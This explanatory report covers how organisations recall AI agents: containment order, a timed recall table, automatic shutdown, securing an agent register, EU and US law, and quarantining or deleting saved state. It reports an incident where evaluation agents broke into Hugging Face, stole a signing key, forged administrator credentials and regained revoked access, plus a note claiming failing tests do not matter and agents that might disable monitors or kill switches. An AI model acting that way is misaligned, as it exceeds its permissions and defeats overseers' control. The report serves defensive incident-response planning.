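Stopping the instance first makes more sense if it is doing damage that needs no credential, such as overwriting files on its own machine. The same applies if the team can end the process in seconds but needs an hour to cancel access at a dozen services.

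An agent may also be partway through a change that has to be completed or reversed. For example, it may have withdrawn money from one account but not yet paid it into another. Cutting its access at that moment prevents it from completing or reversing the transfer. If the transfer is legitimate and takes seconds, the team can let it finish. If the transfer is the reason for the recall, the team should cut access at once and repair the accounts by hand.

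Pausing the machine avoids some of these problems, because a paused instance can't react while the team cancels its credentials. But a paused instance also stops sending signals, so the team must first disable anything that would be triggered when those signals stop. Pausing also leaves another state that somebody could resume.

Saul (2026) warns in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* that responding to an attack can do more damage than the attacker. He manages the team at Amazon's cloud business that helps customers with security incidents. He says that killing an agent corrupts the data of systems that depend on it, and that isolating a database that agents search can take down a company's live service. His slides give no figures or named cases, and his employer sells cloud services. But Wu and colleagues' tests with interrupted payments showed that the risk is real.

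Saul advises companies to settle the difficult choices before an incident. For each part of an AI system, the company writes down the ways to contain it, what each would cost the business, and who has the authority to accept that cost. He also wants every account and key that an AI system creates to have a human owner and a tested procedure for revoking it.

Operators can also intervene without shutting an agent down. Casper and Mindermann describe frameworks that first slow an agent's tool calls, then isolate sensitive resources, and end the agent permanently only in critical cases. They also recommend making whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for both halting the agent and reversing its effects. Google Cloud has suggested grouping an agent's actions so that people can undo them together, which would help more with files and settings than with emails.

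### A timed recall of the release checker

Suppose the company in the earlier example now has a register and a watchdog, a small program that restarts the main instance under its existing entry after five minutes of silence. As before, the engineer discovers the faulty approvals at 3 p.m.

| Time | Step | What survives if the team skips only this step |
|---|---|---|
| 3.02 p.m. | Define the group as all instances under the release checker's identity, their subagents and everything they wrote | The nightly job, if the team takes it for a separate agent |
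| 3.04 | Block new starts under that identity | A helper that the test-running subagent starts at 3.07 |
| 3.06 | Switch off the watchdog and the nightly job | The watchdog, which restarts the main instance at 3.17, and the nightly job, which runs on the first night after somebody lifts the block |
| 3.08 | Cancel both tokens at the services that issued them | The permanent publishing token (the code token expires by about 4 p.m. anyway) |
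| 3.12 | Stop the main instance and both subagents | Three instances that can't publish but can still write files |
| 3.20 | Quarantine the memory folder, scratch directory, snapshot and transcripts | The note that failing tests do not matter, and the noon snapshot |
| 3.30–5.30 | Search for anything the register doesn't list | A copy of the note that a subagent posted on the company's internal wiki |
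| 5.30, and 9 a.m. the next day | Check again, and try both cancelled tokens | The publishing token, if its cancellation failed without anyone noticing |
| 10 a.m. | Allow a restart with a new identity, expiring tokens and a reviewed memory folder | The old configuration, if a colleague copies it to get an urgent release out |

The company's other agents use the same key to the model, so the team can't cancel the key and has to stop the instances individually.

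By 3.12 p.m. the agent can neither run nor publish, but the rest of the recall takes until the next morning. Much of that time is spent on the search and on waiting to confirm that nothing starts at 2 a.m.

The order of the steps matters most for the watchdog. If the team stopped the instances at 3.06 and turned to the watchdog at 3.12, the main instance would already have restarted at 3.11. The block on new starts would not prevent this, because the watchdog uses the existing entry. If the team had also delayed cancelling the tokens, the restarted instance would still have a working publishing token.

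Skipping a step doesn't always cause a failure immediately. The nightly job can't start while the block is in place, so a team that forgot the schedule might conclude after a quiet week that the recall had worked. The company must separately withdraw the faulty releases that customers have already downloaded, because none of these steps does so.

### Automatic and human stopping

Since the July incident, the people on call at OpenAI have been expected to pause the activity behind any alert of the highest severity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the monitoring tools are designed to send that alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. The two limits together allow about an hour between detection and the order to pause. OpenAI's stated goal is fully automatic shutdown for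 severe problems, as part of a system with several levels of response.

The rule could have led OpenAI to act much sooner in July if it had classed the alerts as severe. On 19 July the deadline would have passed at 12:33, about five hours before OpenAI began stopping runs. Under the rule, a genuine alert of the highest severity is now reason enough to pause, whereas on 27 June the on-call staff could decide to let the run continue.

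Agents can still do a lot in an hour. They posted about 400 messages an hour when the second message board began. OpenAI has also sometimes taken longer than an hour, as it did with the run it stopped in September.

Automatic stopping is faster, but false alarms can make it disruptive. Suppose a company runs 10,000 instances a day, its monitor wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, and one instance a month needs stopping. The system would stop 10 instances a day by mistake, or about 300 for every correct stop. That may be tolerable if a stop means a ten-minute pause, but it would be unacceptable if each stop corrupted a customer's data or ended a long training run. An attacker who learned what triggers a stop could also shut down useful agents.

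Casper and Mindermann report that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both warned of approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests begin to approve them without proper scrutiny. The same could happen to staff who receive ten false alarms a day. The 30-minute limit might even encourage them to call an alert false, because that is the only way to avoid a disruptive pause.

The best division of steps between software and people probably depends on how easily the company can reverse each step. Software can block new starts, suspend credentials and pause an instance, and people can lift those measures if the alarm was false. People should decide whether to end an instance for good, widen the recall or delete anything. This is compatible with the Australian Signals Directorate's advice, which recommends rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions after unexpected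 behaviour, and human approval before the deletion of critical records.

Automatic stopping also works better for conditions that software can check without judgement, such as an instance missing from the register, than for deciding whether an unusual plan is dangerous, which is much harder to automate. Lu would end an evaluation when it reaches a preset limit, when something threatens the outer barrier around the test, or when adequate monitoring is lost. The last condition is valuable because the evaluation then stops if an agent disables its monitor or the monitor crashes, instead of continuing with a gap in the record.

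### What organisations have tried

Organisations have used many of these measures separately, some of them during real incidents. Evidence for the whole sequence is missing.

| Part of the procedure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Registration at launch | Agencies recommend registries and cloud companies sell agent identities, but there is no known test in a recall |
| Access checks before each action | Six successful trials by the developers of Nexus |
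| Blocking new starts | OpenAI did this on 20 July 2026, the day after it began stopping runs |
| Disabling tasks that react to silence | A proposal by Lu, without a reported test |
| Revoking access | OpenAI and Hugging Face both did this in July, but OpenAI's agents later regained access |
| Quarantine | OpenAI moved model weights to restricted storage and preserved the old package service's files |
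| Searching and checking again | OpenAI found another active model checkpoint ten days after it began stopping runs |
| Automatic shutdown for severe problems | A goal that OpenAI has announced |

Official guidance tends to name the measures without explaining how to combine them. The *Agentic AI addendum introduction* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency calls for kill switches, rollback and secure decommissioning, and warns that decommissioning agents late can leave their access in place and lead to unintended activity. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends many of the controls that a recall needs but doesn't say in what order to use them. The Singapore report leaves retiring agents to future work. Casper and Mindermann list what that work should cover, including subagents, background tasks, credentials and the preservation of evidence.

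The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is voluntary. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the US government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing the sandboxes used in AI tests. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announces the results of a meeting with more than 400 participants, lists updating NIST's general guidelines for security incidents as future work.

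Drills seem to be rare, judging by ISACA's survey. SecurityWeek described a 2024 CISA exercise in which more than 50 experts from government and industry talked through a security incident involving AI. This was useful practice in sharing information and responding to such incidents, but it didn't test whether anyone could find every copy of an agent.

A company could run a more demanding drill by planting harmless remains before it recalls a test agent. It might hide 20 items, such as a queued job, a copied note, a spare token and a program that acts if the agent goes silent, and tell only the organisers where they are. If the recall team found 16, it would have missed 20 per cent of the planted items. Real remains could be harder to find, because the organisers can only plant the kinds they have thought of.

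### The register as a target

A central register with a stop control creates its own risks. An attacker who took it over could stop all of a company's agents, hide a malicious one or approve new ones. They could also see where every memory store is and which credentials exist. A fault could be almost as disruptive as an attack, since no agent could start or renew its access while the register was down.

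The July incident gives a concrete reason to worry about this. OpenAI reports that agents used the signing key they had stolen from its package service to forge administrator credentials. A register that signs credentials would have a similar key. Agents also gained administrator access to one of the groups of machines OpenAI used for research, the kind of system that would enforce registration.

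The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a central service that decides on every request, but it also tells organisations not to rely on a single security mechanism. A company can follow both recommendations by dividing the powers between systems. If one system keeps the register and another issues credentials, an attacker would need to control both to create a working agent with a false entry. The stop control should be able to withdraw permission but never grant it. Someone who gained control of it could then cause a serious outage, but couldn't use it to take over the agents.

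The stop control also has to be out of the agents' reach. Casper and Mindermann cite a Singapore government case study on OpenClaw, which recommends running kill switches on a separate system that the agent can't tamper with. The company might require two people to approve stopping many agents at once, but let any on-call engineer pause a single agent.

The company could keep copies of the register's history on a separate system where nobody can alter old entries. It could then detect deletions and continue a recall if the register failed. Regularly comparing the register with bills and process lists would help reveal false entries, as long as those records come from systems the register doesn't control.

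The company must also decide what happens when the register is down. Refusing to start new agents is the safer choice, but stopping every running agent at once could do more harm than the outage. Running agents could continue until their current credentials expire, which would give the company a few minutes or hours to repair the register, depending on how long it has set credentials to last. Each machine also needs a local way to stop its agents without the register, in case a recall is necessary during that time, and on-call staff need to know how to use it.

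## Legal duties, and whether recalled state is kept or deleted

After a company stops an agent and quarantines its saved state, it must decide whether to keep or delete that state. AI laws offer little guidance because they mostly deal with models and running systems, not saved state.

### What EU law means by a recall

Under the EU's AI Act, providers develop AI systems or models, and deployers use a system under their own authority. *Article 3*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines a recall as "any measure aiming to achieve the return to the provider" of a system that deployers already have, to take it out of service, or to disable its use. A withdrawal aims to keep a system that is still in the supply chain off the market.

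Both definitions depend on what the measure aims at, so a provider that tells every customer to disable an agent has carried out a recall even if some customers ignore the message. Disabling a system's use probably extends to its snapshots, since restoring one would mean using the system again. The phrase much less plausibly covers notes that a different system reads. If an outside supplier had built the release checker and disabled it for every customer, the recall would meet the definition even if the note about failing tests stayed in the shared folder.

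National authorities can order recalls of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 83* describes one route, which starts when a provider does not correct paperwork faults, such as missing technical documentation, in time.

For general-purpose models, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*. The Act defines recall and withdrawal only for systems, so it is unclear what recalling a model involves. Customers usually reach a large model over the internet and have nothing to return, so the provider would presumably stop serving the model. That would leave customers' transcripts and memory stores where they are. In Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate*, Lucilla Sioli, who directs the Commission's AI Office, described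 the power more narrowly, as restricting a model's availability on the European market "in extreme cases". Such a restriction might not stop instances that the provider runs for itself.

Article 93 has two other provisions that could apply to saved state. The Commission may request mitigation measures if its evaluation of a model raises serious concern about a systemic risk, and it can make a provider's commitments on such a risk binding. For example, a provider could commit to quarantining its agents' memory stores.

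### Whether the Act covers testing

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking an internal test. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market or into service.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports a dispute over what this exemption covers, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes both sides. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service because the agent escaped. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but argued that it becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said this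 had happened with Hugging Face, which has EU customers.

The official's argument relies on the effects of the escape, but the exemption depends on what the company was doing and when. The Act treats testing in real-world conditions differently. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, which is about medical AI, notes that some activity described as research could count as real-world testing and fall under the Act. But an accidental break-in doesn't fit well with the Act's definition of such testing, which is a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, meant to gather reliable data.

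Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, examines a different argument, which starts from everyday use inside a company:

1. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". A company that gives its European staff an agent may therefore have put that agent into service.
2. For models, the Act mentions only placing on the market. However, a passage in its preamble treats a model as on the market once the provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.
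3. The most capable internal agents are models built into systems with tools, so the Act's duties could apply to both.

The same passage makes an exception for models used purely internally, if the use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. A separate exemption covers systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads it narrowly, borrowing EU chemicals law's distinction between laboratory-scale experiments under controlled conditions and research aimed at a product. The exemption would probably cover a model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study it, but probably not an agent that helps to build the company's next product.

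This argument is fairly persuasive for coding agents that European staff use every day. It is weaker for the July evaluation, which was testing in the ordinary sense and may not have taken place in the EU. The Commission might have an easier case with GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI also sells that model. If it was already on sale in the EU in July, the evaluation was not pre-release testing.

The Commission's guidelines could also help with unreleased models, but they don't settle whether the legal duties cover them. The guidelines date a model's lifecycle from "the start of the large pre-training run", as quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The duties then apply to all later phases of development, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. However, the definition of a general-purpose model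 excludes models used for research before they reach the market.

By 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings against both companies could begin in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the requests deal with issues such as security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The Commission has published nothing to indicate that it asked what happened to the agents' saved state.

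Timing may also matter. The journalist Joana Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the duties for general-purpose models began in 2025, but the Commission could investigate, order corrections and impose fines only from 2 August 2026. The break-in happened between those dates.

### Shutdown and incident reports in the United States

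In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to stop their models, but the governor vetoed it. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill's text in the AI law archive AGORA, defines a "full shutdown" as stopping the training of a covered model, the model itself if the developer controlled it, and all derivatives the developer controlled. Covered models were mainly those whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million.

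Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a full shutdown promptly and a written description of when it would do so. The developer would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability for customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model.

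Derivatives included copies of a model combined with other software, so the definition of full shutdown would have covered a model running in a harness. But an agent that exists only as saved state on a disk is no longer operating, so a developer could have completed a full shutdown while keeping every snapshot and memory store. The definition also did not require the shutdown to last.

California's current law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of it. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.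 They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default.

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It is unclear whether the July break-in qualifies. Three of the four kinds of incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the threshold is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit that behavior. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception of OpenAI, so that exclusion might not apply, but someone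 would still have to show that the model deceived OpenAI in this way and that this materially increased catastrophic risk.

SB 53 doesn't require a company to stop an agent or secure its memory. But if a company's published framework includes a procedure for recalling memory stores, its duty to follow the framework would make that procedure enforceable. The law also gives a company a reason not to promise too much.

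New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the Act requires the same frameworks as California's law and defines catastrophic risk the same way. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, which describes the Act before its final amendment, gives a deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents, shorter than California's. Reports must state whether an incident involved internal use. IRMI, a publisher of insurance information, notes that the Act gives private parties no right to sue, so a company whose systems were damaged by an agent would have to rely on other laws.

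| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main provision for a recall | Does it reach memory stores and snapshots? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with some duties still to come | The Commission can request the recall of a general-purpose model | Not expressly, though binding commitments could include them |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed | Developers must be able to carry out a full shutdown | No, as long as nothing is running |
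| SB 53 | In force | Developers must manage risks from internal use and report incidents | Only if the developer's own framework does |
| RAISE Act | Applies from January 2027 | Much the same, with faster reports | Only if the developer's own framework does |

### Reasons to keep recalled state

Investigators need agents' records as evidence. Wijk and colleagues could reconstruct the July attack because OpenAI still had the agents' transcripts and message board. Deleting such records may also be unlawful, since US courts can penalise a party for destroying relevant evidence when it had reason to expect a lawsuit. Bot Mutiny lists a lawsuit against OpenAI over the break-in and a report that the US Federal Trade Commission has demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI calls the lawsuit completely without merit.

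Some laws require logs in any case. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. A transcript makes a good log, but it is also what someone would need to resume the agent. A company could instead keep a record of times, tool calls and results without the model's own text. That would show what the agent did, but often not why.

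Customers may also want their work back. A supplier that recalls a coding agent halfway through a week-long task can usually return the code and keep the agent's notes in quarantine. A customer who needs the plan in those notes should get it only after a person has checked it for instructions that another agent might follow.

Another reason to keep recalled state is that AI systems may have interests of their own. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022), Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman propose preserving enough information about the most advanced AI systems to reconstruct them later, when people might understand them better and be able to give them a better existence. Ideally, the developer would store the full state of each instance when it ends. If that costs too much, the developer could keep the weights, inputs and random numbers needed to recreate the state. Bostrom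 and Shulman suggest that spending around 0.1 per cent of the budget on such storage may be reasonable.

Anthropic made a narrower commitment in November 2025, when it promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. The promise doesn't cover an instance's conversation or memory, which might be what matters if the instance has interests of its own.

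The case for preservation is that deletion is permanent, while storage leaves the choice to people who may know more later. The main objections are that nobody knows whether current systems have interests, and that preservation might not serve those interests if they exist. For example, a thief could run thousands of copies of a stored instance and treat them badly. The proposal is to store instances rather than keep them running, so a company could follow it and still carry out a recall.

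The cost depends heavily on what the company stores. Suppose it runs 10,000 instances a day, each with a 4-megabyte transcript, and storage costs $20 per terabyte a month. A year of transcripts would take up 14.6 terabytes and cost about $290 a month to keep. If the company also kept an 8-gigabyte snapshot of each instance's machine, a year of snapshots would take up 29,200 terabytes and cost about $584,000 a month. Keeping only the transcripts and the model checkpoint would cost far less and preserve much of each instance, but not the files on its machine.

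### Reasons to delete it

Someone can resume or read whatever the company keeps. The key material that OpenAI's agents reused on 19 July had survived by accident. A deliberate archive would be better protected but more attractive to thieves, because it would hold working attack methods, private code and possibly live credentials in one place.

Recalled state can also contain personal data, such as a customer's messages or a colleague's address. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to keep personal data only as long as they need it for a stated purpose, and lets people request its erasure in many circumstances. It makes exceptions for legal obligations and legal claims, so a lawsuit can justify keeping a transcript for a time. No exception mentions an AI system's interests. A company that wanted to keep an instance for the instance's own sake might first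 have to remove the personal data, which would make the stored state inexact.

A company may also want to delete records because they are embarrassing, so the team whose agent failed shouldn't decide alone that privacy requires deletion.

### Why deletion is hard to prove

A deletion record usually shows only that one storage system removed one item. The contents may survive in several other places:

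- Backups. If a company deletes a memory folder on 1 March and keeps nightly backups for 30 days, the folder can still come back at any time until the end of the month. If someone restores an old backup before then, the new backups will include the folder again.
- Search indexes. An agent's search tool may store passages from its notes together with numbers that represent their meaning. Deleting a note doesn't necessarily remove it from the index.
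- Summaries. As Chen and colleagues found, a summary can still reveal what someone has deleted from the original messages.
- Copies that others hold. OpenAI can't make everyone who has downloaded the notes from the German wiki delete their copy.
- Models trained on the transcripts. The training spreads what a model learns across its weights, so there is no separate record to remove.

Researchers have methods for making a model "unlearn" material, but they usually check the result by testing whether the model still produces the material, and a question outside those tests might bring it out. It is more dependable to return to a checkpoint from before the transcripts entered training and repeat the later stages without them, but this could be very expensive for a large model.

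Regulators have sometimes required companies to delete both data and what they derived from it. In a 2021 settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app maker Everalbum to delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The order also covered numerical representations of faces from users who had not given express consent. A similar order for a recalled agent could cover indexes and trained models, although the company would still have to find them.

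A company can make a stronger claim of deletion if it encrypts each agent's state with a separate key from the start, because destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including those in backups. Destroying the key doesn't affect unencrypted copies, such as a note that an agent posted on a wiki, and the company has to show that nobody copied the key. A company can also put harmless marker strings in agents' memory stores and search for them after a deletion. Finding a marker proves that something survived, but finding none is weaker evidence that everything was deleted, because a summary might keep an agent's plan and drop the marker.

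A company can therefore rarely prove that recalled state no longer exists anywhere. It can instead list the systems it searched, the copies it deleted, the date the last backup expires and the places it could not check.

### Quarantine and who should hold the keys

In most cases quarantine is a better first step than deletion, because a company can delete quarantined state later but can't recover what it has deleted. Quarantine doesn't resolve every conflict, since the company still holds the personal data, which could be stolen. Each item should therefore have a date by which somebody must justify keeping it.

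The company doesn't need to treat everything alike. These defaults would suit most recalls:

| Material | Default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens and passwords | Cancel them, then delete them and keep only their identifiers | Investigators rarely need the secret itself |
| Transcripts and logs | Quarantine them until investigations and lawsuits end | They are the best record of what the agent did and why |
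| Memory stores | Quarantine them whole, and release checked facts and users' files | Plans and facts are often in the same notes |
| Machine snapshots | Copy out the evidence, then delete them unless a legal duty requires the whole snapshot | They are large, easy to resume and may contain secrets |
| Faulty model checkpoint | Keep it in restricted storage | Researchers may need it to find the cause |

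Someone who gives weight to the interests of AI systems would probably keep at least some of the snapshots too.

Studying quarantined state takes a lot of work, so investigators may want an AI model to do some of the reading, as Wijk and colleagues did. Letting an agent read the files would defeat the quarantine, but a model on an isolated machine, without tools or lasting memory, could summarise them for a person. The summaries would also need to be quarantined, because they might repeat the recalled agent's plan. Using an unrelated model would reduce the risk that it shares the agent's faults.

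The keys to the quarantine should be kept where agents can't reach them. This rules out the company's ordinary secrets store, because OpenAI's agents read from that kind of store in July.

If the company alone holds the keys, it can restart the agent or destroy evidence against itself. OpenAI isolated its recalled weights under its own control, so outsiders currently have to trust it not to do either. Giving the only key to a regulator would remove that conflict of interest but create another, since a government might want the attack methods for its own use. A single break-in at the regulator could also expose the state of many companies' agents.

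It is safer to split the key using secret sharing, which can divide it into three shares so that any two can rebuild it and one alone reveals nothing. The company's security team, an outside custodian and an independent auditor might hold one each. No holder could open the quarantine alone, and if one lost or destroyed its share, the other two could still recover the evidence. The state would be deleted for good only if at least two holders destroyed their shares and nobody had kept a copy of the rebuilt key, so the holders should rebuild it only on an isolated machine that erases it after each use.
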